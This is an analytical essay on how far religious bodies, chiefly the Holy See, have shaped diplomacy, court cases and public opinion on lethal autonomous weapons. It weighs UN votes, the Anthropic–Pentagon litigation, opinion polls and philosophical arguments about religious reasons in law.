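Archbishop Tomasi delivered the *Holy See Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Drones* (Tomasi, 2013) to the CCW's members on 14 November 2013, and the next day they agreed to hold their first meeting of experts on lethal autonomous weapons. The timing doesn't show that the statement led to the decision, because France had proposed the meeting, and a UN investigator and a new coalition of campaigners had been pressing for action since the spring.

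The Holy See was one of the first five states to support a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, and by October 2019 there were 30. Mauri's *The Holy See's Position on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* lists them, and they include Austria and 15 Latin American countries, all historically Catholic. This suggests Catholic influence but doesn't establish it, since Italy, Poland, Spain and the Philippines are also historically Catholic and are not on the list. Latin America also has its own tradition of disarmament, since its governments agreed in 1967 to keep nuclear weapons out of the region.

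The same pattern appeared in 2026, when seven states proposed treaty negotiations before November's review conference. All of them except New Zealand have a Catholic heritage. But Austria, Ireland and Mexico had also led the way to earlier bans on cluster bombs or nuclear weapons, so their diplomatic record explains their position at least as well as their religion does.

The Holy See may have influenced one piece of wording in the CCW's guiding principles. In November 2017 its delegate warned the CCW's expert group against giving robots an "electronic personality". Two years later, the CCW's members endorsed principles under which states should not treat these technologies as if they were human. The match is close, but the European Parliament had raised the idea of electronic personality in early 2017, and many lawyers and engineers had objected to it too.

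Religious bodies have more clearly borrowed from secular bodies than influenced them. Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, and churches and the Holy See later adopted it. In May 2025 the Holy See (2025) backed a binding ban "by 2026", a deadline the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had set two years earlier.

The Holy See's diplomats also turned their moral objection into a legal one. In 2018 they began to cite the Martens Clause, which dates from 1899 and appears in the CCW's preamble. In cases no treaty covers, the clause still protects civilians and fighters under "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience", so a weapon could be unlawful even if no treaty mentions it. The Holy See argued that letting a machine kill people violates those standards, even if the machine hits only lawful targets and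 someone accepts responsibility.

A government can accept this argument without sharing any Catholic belief, which makes it useful in Geneva. This also makes the Church's influence harder to detect, because a persuaded state would cite the clause and not the Church. Human Rights Watch had already used the clause against autonomous weapons in 2012, so the Holy See did not introduce it to the debate.

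The clause has limited force. The International Court of Justice cited it in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, but could not say whether a state might lawfully use them when its survival was at stake. Applying the clause also requires establishing what the public conscience demands. In a 2024 statement, the Holy See saw a growing "conscience publique" in conferences such as one Austria had hosted in Vienna. People who attend a conference on regulating autonomous weapons are not a representative sample of the public, and opinion surveys would be better evidence.

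Governments have mostly disappointed the Holy See. Zengarini's *Holy See urges international agreement on killer robots* (2021) reported that at the CCW's 2021 review conference, the Holy See regretted how little the experts had done to start negotiations on a treaty. After Leo XIV appealed for a ban in October, the Holy See submitted a position paper dated 19 November, while the 2026 conference was under way. According to Catholic World Report's *Holy See to UN weapons conference* (2026), the paper asked for a binding agreement and, until there was one, a moratorium on developing the weapons. InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026) reported that the Holy See wanted to ban weapons that select people as targets. The Red Cross had already asked for such a ban in 2021.

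Two days later, the conference ended with neither a moratorium nor a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers the weapons, according to JURIST. Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, but the CCW works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. The Holy See, as a full member, could do the same, but that does little to help it get the treaty it wants.

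The outcome was still an improvement on 2021, since the experts now have a mandate to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) includes Leo among the many voices urging quick action, but gives no sign that he persuaded any government. The Swiss diplomat who chaired the conference defended the compromise as what the consensus rule allowed.

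### Votes in New York

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so its votes show more clearly what governments want. Its first resolution on autonomous weapons, which Austria introduced, passed in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4. In it, the Assembly asked the secretary-general to collect the views of states and others. In 2026, 163 states supported the latest resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The Holy See is only an observer in the Assembly, so it can speak but not vote.

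Judging by the American record, religious argument may have little effect on policy. The United States voted for the 2023 resolution but, after a change of president, voted against its successor in 2025. The Vatican's position had not changed between the two votes, so the reversal was evidently a response to something other than religious argument.

On 25 August 2026, Guterres and the president of the Red Cross renewed their joint appeal for new rules. Fortune's *UN warns world is 'dangerously close' to letting machines autonomously target* (2026) describes an appeal based on the speed of weapons development and on warnings from scientists and engineers. The appeal stops short of a blanket ban. Its phrase "moral red line" could be religious language, and Guterres is a practising Catholic, but if faith shaped his views, it did so privately. Historians may learn more about its influence from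 his papers than from the appeal.

### Interfaith statements and the June 2026 appeal

In 2014 the Dutch peace organisation PAX began collecting signatures for an interfaith declaration that called robotic warfare "an affront to human dignity". More than 160 religious leaders and organisations eventually signed it. Faith groups issued further joint statements in 2021 and 2023.

In 2021 the CCW's review conference failed to start treaty negotiations, but in 2023 the General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons. The voting rules are a simpler explanation for this difference than the work of faith groups, who made a similar effort both times. A single state can block a decision in the CCW, but Russia voted against the 2023 resolution and could not stop it.

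The June 2026 appeal called for much more than a ban on autonomous weapons. Its 226 signatories included the World Council of Churches, Amnesty International, many local groups, and individual experts and representatives of technology companies. They issued it during a UN meeting on military AI in Geneva from 15 to 17 June. According to *Joint declaration signed in Geneva against use of AI in warfare* (Palombaro, 2026), they told companies and governments to "cease supplying" AI for the "military kill chain", the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. They also wanted governments to stop using AI tools, including large language models, in targeting.

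The signatories' demand would cover a program that only suggests targets to an officer, because they thought very fast suggestions reduce human review to a formality. They cited the speed of American strikes on Iran and made a similar charge about Israel's systems. Their demand is stricter than what Leo XIV or Andrew Walker, the Southern Baptist ethicist, asked for, since neither ruled out AI that helps identify targets.

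There is no sign that the appeal led any government to stop using AI for targeting or any company to cancel a contract. Even if it had, the churches' influence would be difficult to separate from Amnesty's. The World Council of Churches probably made the appeal more respectable to some readers, and it can reach congregations through its member churches, which human rights groups cannot do. But the signatories' main arguments concern the laws of war and unreliable data, and most of those arguments would be the same if no church had signed.

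### A bishop on a parliamentary committee

Britain reserves 26 seats in the House of Lords, the upper house of its legislature, for Church of England bishops. One of them, Christopher Cocksworth, then bishop of Coventry, served on the House's committee on AI in weapon systems in 2023. He had already called the weapons a "unique menace" in the World Council of Churches' 2021 guide.

The committee published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, on 1 December 2023. It wanted the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, ensure human control throughout a weapon's life, and seek a ban on AI in nuclear command systems. It did not insist on a treaty and accepted that international talks might produce non-binding measures instead. The bishop on the committee, who regards these weapons as a menace, may have wanted stronger recommendations, but the members also included former defence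 ministers and a former head of the armed forces.

The government replied in February 2024 and declined to adopt a definition. It repeated that Britain did not intend to create weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human involvement". The Ministry of Defence had already used that standard in a June 2022 policy document, before the committee existed, so the standard cannot have come from the inquiry.

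Cocksworth's membership proves that a religious figure took part in the drafting, but the published report presents the whole committee's view and does not show which sentences he wrote or changed. The same problem applies to the Catholic bishop on Germany's commission on driverless cars.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic allowed American national security agencies to use its AI model, Claude, but prohibited its use for "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered the Pentagon to put the words "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 26 February Anthropic refused to accept them. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion, Hegseth determined on 3 March that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk". Three days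 later, the Pentagon ordered Claude's removal within 180 days.

Anthropic sued on 9 March. Four days later, 14 Catholic scholars who were not parties to the case filed a brief supporting the company, according to The Boston Pilot's *Catholic moral theologians, ethicists back Anthropic in government AI showdown*. The scholars argued that Anthropic was acting as a responsible corporate citizen and did not threaten the supply chain. They described its limits as "minimal standards of ethical conduct" and said it was reasonable to set boundaries on technology that can violate life, dignity and freedom, according to Crux's *Prominent Catholic thinkers pen brief for embattled AI giant Anthropic* (2026). Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists (2026) also asked the federal appeals court in Washington to suspend the Pentagon's decision during its review.

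Two courts reached opposite results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in a parallel case, finding that the Pentagon had retaliated against the company for its speech and acted arbitrarily (Isenberg, 2026, *Anthropic Beat the Pentagon in Court*). On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion two to one, under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that Claude posed a risk. In October the theologians asked the full court to rehear the case, as did Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, and other former security officials, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. On 20 November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably rehear it.

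Anthropic's refusal came before the Catholic brief, so the brief did not cause it. The brief also does not seem to explain Lin's ruling, because free speech and fair procedure would protect a company that objected to autonomous weapons for any reason. The judges in Washington had the brief before them and ruled against the company.

Anthropic and the theologians also agreed for different reasons. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February that AI was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, but that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence. Better engineering could remove that objection but not the Catholic one, so the theologians may one day oppose the company they defended.

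If Anthropic ultimately wins, the ruling would protect a supplier that wants to set limits, which would help religious engineers and investors who press companies to set them. But it would not forbid the Pentagon to use autonomous weapons, and other companies, including OpenAI, have continued to supply the Pentagon with AI.

### Promises of human control

Three governments spoke in favour of human control in November 2026. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, China said in its account of the talks that AI should always remain under human control. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, although Voice of America reported that no written statement included this. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all nations to agree that humans must stay in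 control of AI.

The words resemble Leo's and came six months after his encyclical, but Xi had already agreed with Joe Biden in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Fear that a machine might start a war by mistake is enough to explain both agreements. The Chinese leadership is officially atheist, so it is especially unlikely to have taken its policy from a pope.

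Burnham's main concern, according to his office, was that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. A country could prevent that and still let simple autonomous weapons choose whom to kill. Leo asks that a person exercise conscience in each lethal decision, and none of the three governments has promised that. "Human involvement" could mean only that an officer launches a drone, with no one supervising it afterward.

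A religious argument may still have made such promises more popular with voters or easier for diplomats to propose. Showing this would require a speech, a memo or an official's recollection that links the argument to the promises, and none seems to have been found.

### Do states follow their own scholars?

In Pakistan, the government and the jurists mostly agree, but the government took its position first. It called for a ban on autonomous weapons in May 2013, before any other state, while the Islamic studies by Majid and by Muhammad and Rahmani appeared only in 2025 and 2026. Pakistan also had secular reasons to want a ban. American drones were striking targets on its territory, and India, its larger and richer rival, was likely to acquire autonomous weapons sooner. The scholars may have given a religious justification for a policy that already existed.

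Iran is a better test, since jurists hold the highest offices there. Ali Khamenei's fatwa against nuclear weapons became part of the state's official position, although many foreign governments doubted that Iran acted on it. No comparable ruling on autonomous weapons seems to exist. Iran abstained when a UN General Assembly committee voted on the first resolution on them in November 2023. It builds and exports attack drones, which gives it a practical reason to avoid new limits.

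Israel abstained in the same vote and opposed the 2025 resolution. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the philanthropic group Lex International counted Israel among the main opponents of treaty negotiations, along with the United States, Russia and India. Israeli diplomats have argued in Geneva that autonomous weapons might protect civilians better than soldiers do. Rabbi Abraham made a similar argument in 2018, while Nevins rejected autonomous killing in 2019. But Israel was building weapons such as the Harpy drone long before either rabbi wrote. Nevins also belongs to a movement that has few members in Israel and no official standing there.

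The contrast is sharper in the Gulf. Abdallah bin Bayyah, the head of the Emirates' fatwa council, supports the Rome Call, and a Saudi government body helped launch the Riyadh Charter. Yet both countries abstained in the November 2023 vote. Both texts concern AI in general, so the abstentions do not make the religious statements insincere. The texts may be general partly because a religious body that depends on a government has a reason not to embarrass it over its weapons.

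### The nuclear precedent

Church authorities have tried to ban a weapon before. In 1139 the Second Lateran Council condemned the crossbow. The weapon let a peasant with little training kill a knight, and Mauri suggests that the knights' interests strongly influenced the ban. Armies kept using crossbows for centuries despite it.

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons was a greater success. The Holy See took part in the 2017 negotiations, was one of the 122 states that voted for the text, and ratified the treaty on the day it opened for signature. The World Council of Churches and Soka Gakkai International worked with the campaign that promoted it. In the preamble, the negotiators recognised the efforts of "religious leaders", alongside those of the Red Cross, parliamentarians, academics and survivors of the atomic bombings. The record on autonomous weapons contains no similar acknowledgement,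 though this one does not show whether the treaty would have failed without the religious leaders.

Catholic Culture's *Vatican diplomat hails importance of Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* reports that 70 states had ratified the treaty by late 2026, including the Holy See but none of the nuclear powers. Leo XIV has warned that the treaty may remain "largely symbolic", but the Vatican diplomat Archbishop Christophe-Zakhia El-Kassis told a UN conference on 30 November that its significance "cannot be overstated". These statements can both be true if the treaty matters as a moral standard but has not yet eliminated any warheads.

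Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could take the same route. A majority in the General Assembly can open negotiations without the consent of the United States or Russia, and 163 votes would be more than enough if those states were willing to support negotiations. The countries with the most advanced weapons would probably stay out. States that join can also leave when they feel threatened. Poland, one of Europe's most Catholic countries, withdrew from the landmine treaty in February 2026 because it feared Russia, although the Holy See remains a member.

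A treaty can affect companies even if their governments reject it. The United States never joined the 2008 convention on cluster bombs, but Textron, the last American company making them, announced in 2016 that it would stop, after orders fell and many foreign banks refused to invest in such weapons. AI companies sell to far more civilian customers than Textron did, so a ban might influence them even if the Pentagon never accepted it.

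## Do religious positions change what the public accepts?

Most people already agree that humans should control decisions to kill, but nobody has shown that religious leaders persuaded them. Much of the opposition to autonomous weapons weakens when people hear that the machines would make fewer mistakes. The best evidence on whether a pope can change minds about a policy comes from climate change, where the effect seems limited and heavily dependent on politics.

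### Two senses of public legitimacy

A practice has public legitimacy in one sense if people accept it, and in another if they have good reason to accept it. Suppose a city's residents welcome driverless taxis because the operator has hidden its crash reports. They accept the taxis, but without good reason. If the taxis had an excellent published safety record and a frightening film led residents to reject them, the residents would be doing so despite having good reason to accept them.

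*The Moral Legitimacy of Drone Strikes* (2022) draws on both senses. It cites scholars who call legitimacy "a sociological phenomenon" and also discusses moral rules meant to protect civilians. Surveys and experiments can measure only acceptance. If most people call a weapon immoral, we learn what they believe, but they could be mistaken.

The difference matters for the Martens Clause, which invokes the "public conscience". In Duck of Minerva's *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), the political scientist Charli Carpenter recalled her 2013 survey, in which most Americans, including most military personnel, opposed autonomous weapons. Michael Horowitz replied in Duck of Minerva's *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016) that such polls mix views on autonomy with views on weapons, since a person who opposes all weapons will oppose these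 too. A deeper problem is that if the public conscience is just majority opinion, a good advertising campaign could make a weapon lawful.

### What people say about autonomous weapons

In March 2026 Morning Consult polled 2,200 American adults for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group. According to ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 75% agreed with the broad statement that decisions about lethal force "should involve meaningful human judgment". A smaller majority, 57%, disagreed that AI weapons should ever decide by themselves to take a life, while 29% agreed.

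Opposition is weaker when the question is about building weapons. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reported a Gallup poll in which 48% of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39% supported it. Their answers changed when Gallup asked them to suppose another country was working on such weapons.

The largest recent study, *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), surveyed 9,000 people online in nine countries between January and March. On a scale from 1 to 7, Americans gave an average of 6.05 to the statement that machines must never decide who lives or dies "without human control". But the same people gave an average of 4.31, just above the midpoint, when rating how appropriate it would be for an AI-controlled defence system to destroy enemy units "without human intervention". The German averages were 6.17 and 4.15.

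Taken literally, the two answers conflict. Some respondents may have pictured the enemy units as empty vehicles, or thought that defence justified an exception, as Muhammad and Rahmani do. Others may sincerely hold the principle but not have considered what it rules out. A church that cites the first figure to support a ban should also cite the second.

The study has no data on religion, but its country averages don't suggest that a Catholic heritage makes people less accepting of the defence system. On a seven-point scale, Spain (4.87), Italy (4.65) and France (4.42) were all more accepting of it than Britain (3.89), Germany (4.15) or Finland (4.22). These comparisons are rough, since people in different countries may use the scale differently. Within countries, believing that AI benefits society predicted acceptance of the system about four times as strongly as principled opposition predicted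 rejection.

### Older polls and the "moral line"

Campaigners still often cite three Ipsos polls on autonomous weapons. Opposition was 56% in January 2017 and 61% in December 2018, according to Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of* (2019). In December 2020, Ipsos surveyed nearly 19,000 people in 28 countries and found 62% opposed, 21% in favour and 17% unsure (Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Survey Shows Opposition Remains Strong* (2021)). Each poll covered more countries than the last, so the small rise in opposition may not be a real trend. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots commissioned the 2020 poll, and Human Rights Watch commissioned the 2018 poll on the campaign's behalf.

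Amnesty International reported that 66% of opponents in the 2018 poll were concerned that the weapons would "cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill". Since 61% of respondents were opposed, that is about 40% of everyone surveyed. This is the closest thing to a count of people who share the religious objection. More than half of the opponents also worried that nobody would be accountable.

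Differences between countries do not obviously follow religious lines. Support was highest in India (50%) and Israel (41%), while opposition was strongest in Turkey, South Korea and Hungary. Israel and South Korea differed sharply even though both have armed enemies nearby.

### How firm is the moral objection?

*Algorithmic Aversion?*, an experiment by Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka, tested how easily such views change. In June 2022 they asked 999 Americans to imagine a UN-backed force about to strike an insurgent camp in a Nigerian village. The commander could use a drone whose pilot picks the target or an autonomous one that picks its own target. When participants had no information about errors, only 7% preferred the autonomous drone.

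Other participants read either that the two drones were equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents or that the autonomous one was somewhat less likely to. The odds of choosing the autonomous drone were about ten times higher when it was described as less likely to make this mistake. A larger advantage had no clear further effect, so some people evidently reject the autonomous drone however well it performs.

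The researchers also tested the two objections that matter most to religious critics, accountability and human dignity. Telling people that officers would be held accountable for unlawful deaths did not make them more willing to use the autonomous drone. In a follow-up survey, the researchers found only limited evidence that people who cared more about human dignity were more opposed to it. Many Americans who agree with Leo XIV's conclusion therefore seem to do so for a reason he considers secondary, and he could lose their support if the machines improve.

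In *Morally opposed?*, Horowitz and Maxey (2026) used two American surveys and found that moral conviction about autonomous weapons is common, but that some attitudes depend on results, especially the protection of civilians. Those attitudes can also be moral convictions. Someone who rejects these weapons because they would kill more children has a moral objection, though it differs from the Pope's.

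People outside the United States also respond to error rates. Rosendorf and colleagues repeated the exercise in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, and people in all four countries responded similarly to information about risk, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* Brazil has more Catholics than any other country and China's ruling party is officially atheist, so a large difference between the two might have suggested that religion mattered. Support was higher in China, but politics could explain that as easily as religion.

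### Are religious people warier of AI?

Little evidence exists on this question, and none of it points to a large difference. In 2023 Mustafa Karataş and Keisha Cutright reported experiments in which people who had just thought about God were more willing to consider an AI's recommendations on topics from films to dental procedures. The researchers suggested that thinking about God makes people feel small and reminds them that humans err. Other psychologists challenged the finding in the same journal a year later, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on it.

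For driverless cars, the largest dataset comes from the Moral Machine, a website where volunteers chose whom a car with failed brakes should spare. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2018) analysed the answers of nearly half a million people who also gave personal details. More religious people were more inclined to save humans over pets, but only by about a tenth of a percentage point. The study did not measure willingness to ride in a driverless car.

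Familiarity with AI probably affects what people accept more than faith does. *Adopting AI* (2023), which used American surveys from 2018 and 2020, found that people who knew more about AI were more supportive of autonomous cars, autonomous surgery and every other autonomous technology in the study except weapons. The Pew Research Center found in late 2022 that 60% of Americans would be uncomfortable if their doctor relied on AI for diagnosis and treatment. There seem to be no surveys that compare Catholic, Protestant, Muslim, Jewish and Buddhist patients on that point, so religious leaders have to guess what their own members accept.

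### Who has heard of *Magnifica Humanitas*?

No pollster seems to have published a figure for how many people have heard of Leo's encyclical, though it did well on social media. One Catholic's Instagram video of herself and a friend studying the text over margaritas had more than 3 million views, according to *Love my woke pope*, an Associated Press story on WYMG. But that count may include repeat views, and people who watched the video may not have read the encyclical.

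The evidence on agreement is better. Days after the encyclical appeared, YouGov asked 1,604 American citizens about five statements on AI without saying who had made them. In YouGov's *Trump's base keeps shrinking, plus polls on AI, Ebola, and more* (2026), 83% agreed with Leo's statement that AI systems have no experiences and do not know from within what love or responsibility mean, and 61% agreed that people can embrace AI to relieve suffering as long as they keep their capacity for relationship and love.

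Scanlon (2026), in *Poll*, reported for the Catholic agency OSV News that these people "agreed with Pope Leo". They did not know they were agreeing with him, so the poll is not evidence that he influenced them. Neither statement mentions weapons. Leo bases his argument about killing on the first, but a person can accept it and still think that a machine without feelings makes a good sentry.

Ignitum Today's *New Research from the American Beliefs Study Offers Insight into Catholic Views* (2026) describes another survey, in which Catholics welcomed AI as a tool for ministry but not as a substitute for human connection. ACS Technologies, which sells software to churches, collected their answers in March, two months before the encyclical, so the encyclical could not have influenced them.

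YouGov could test the Pope's influence cheaply by repeating the poll and attributing the statements to him for a random half of the sample. Any difference between the two halves' answers would be the effect of his name.

### What Pope Francis did for climate opinion

No experiment seems to have tested a religious leader's message about AI. The closest evidence concerns *Laudato si'*, the encyclical in which Pope Francis called for action on climate change in June 2015. Jonathon Schuldt and colleagues (2017) showed some American participants a photograph of Francis before asking them about climate change. Those who saw it were more likely to regard climate change as a moral issue. Participants were assigned at random, so the photograph probably caused the difference. But they read no argument from the encyclical, and people can regard a problem as moral without accepting any particular policy.

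Nan Li and colleagues (2016) surveyed about 2,750 Americans just before and just after Pope Francis's 2015 encyclical on climate change, and found no general rise in concern about the climate. Liberals who had heard of the encyclical were more worried than liberals who had not, while conservatives who had heard of it were less worried than other conservatives. Conservative Catholics who knew of it also considered Francis less credible on climate change. The study was not an experiment, so the encyclical may not have caused these differences. People who follow the news closely may already have been more divided.

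Researchers at Yale and George Mason universities interviewed the same Americans in the spring and autumn of 2015. In the second round, 17% of them, and 35% of the Catholics, said that Pope Francis had influenced their views on global warming. People are poor judges of what has influenced them, so the true shares may be higher or lower.

The results may not carry over to AI. By 2015 Americans had argued about the climate for decades and the parties had taken sides. Fewer people have a settled view on autonomous weapons, which could make a pope's opinion count for more. But campaigners against these weapons are asking governments to give up something that might win a war, and fear of an enemy could easily outweigh what a pope says. Leo also differs from Francis in being an American who has quarrelled publicly with his own president.

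### Do believers follow their party?

Critics' best evidence that believers listen to politicians before clergy comes from the quarrel. In April 2026, YouGov (2026) asked Americans whether they agreed more with Pope Leo or with Donald Trump and JD Vance about the war in Iran. Catholics chose Leo by 42% to 31%, while Protestants chose Trump and Vance by 44% to 39%. Democrats chose Leo by 85% to 4%, and Republicans chose Trump and Vance by 66% to 10%. Support for Leo therefore differed by three points between Catholics and Protestants, but by 75 points between the parties.

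Party also affects how Catholics see the Pope. Between August 2025 and June 2026, the share with an unfavourable view of Leo rose from 6% to 22% among Republican-leaning Catholics and from 2% to 5% among Democratic-leaning Catholics, according to Pew Research Center's *More Catholic Democrats than Republicans View Pope Leo Favorably* (2026). The political scientist Michele Margolis has argued that Americans' party loyalties even help determine how religious they become as adults.

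One reply is that YouGov's question about Iran made people choose between the Pope and their party's leaders. When YouGov left Leo's name off his statements about AI, people who disliked him agreed with them at about the same rate as people who liked him. Worry about AI is also common in both parties, with 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans in the same poll saying it was advancing too quickly. In June, 72% of Republican-leaning Catholics still viewed Leo favourably, so most were at least willing to hear him.

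The objection is still strong for the United States. Leo's statements did better without his name attached, which counts against the idea that his name persuades people. Autonomous weapons may also be becoming a party issue, now that the Trump administration has fought Anthropic in court over limits on their use. American polls don't show whether the objection holds in countries such as Nigeria or the Philippines, where parties and churches relate to each other quite differently.

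### Should religious reasons carry special weight?

Even if a pope could persuade millions of people to accept his position, it would remain an open question whether his reasons should count in making law for people of other faiths or none. Philosophers have argued over this for decades. John Rawls held that citizens may bring religious arguments into politics, provided that in due course they also offer reasons that people of other beliefs could accept. Otherwise, in his view, the state would be coercing some citizens on grounds they cannot share.

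Nicholas Wolterstorff, a Protestant philosopher, objected that this is unfair to believers whose faith requires them to base their politics on it. They would have to find a second set of reasons, while a secular utilitarian could give his own. Jürgen Habermas proposed a compromise in which ordinary citizens may argue in religious language, but parliaments and courts must give reasons in terms that everyone can follow.

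Cusimano Love reports that some realists, who explain world politics in terms of power, think religious actors should have no role in it, and that critics in Silicon Valley consider the Church incompetent to discuss AI. She answers that excluding religious voices is an example of the exclusion Leo complains about, and that the Church can speak frankly because it doesn't sell AI. Both points are good reasons to hear the Church, but not to give its arguments more weight than anyone else's.

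Governments also could not give religious positions special weight fairly, because those positions conflict. Leo XIV rejects machines that decide to kill, while Rabbi Navon would let police use them to save lives. A government that deferred to religion as such would need a non-religious reason to choose between them.

Many of the religious conclusions do not need any privilege for religion, because people can defend them on secular grounds. Heyns objected to "death by algorithm" without appealing to God, and an atheist can hold that somebody must answer for each killing. The usual precedent is the US civil rights movement. Martin Luther King preached from the Bible, but people who had never read it could also see that segregation was unjust.

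A religious argument may add nothing in a legislature, but in a congregation it can give members their own reason to support a rule that others support for different reasons. A rule with several independent sources of support may survive the loss of one. If machines become more accurate than soldiers, people who objected only to errors will stop supporting the rule, but those who believe that killing requires a conscience will still have their reason to support it.

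Some religious reasons, however, cannot be put in secular terms. Andrew Walker's claim that an enemy is a person and not a "dataset" makes sense without Genesis, but Muhammad and Rahmani's argument that a machine cannot fight because it cannot worship depends on Islam. Their argument may properly guide a Muslim officer's conscience, but a parliament of mixed beliefs would need their other arguments.
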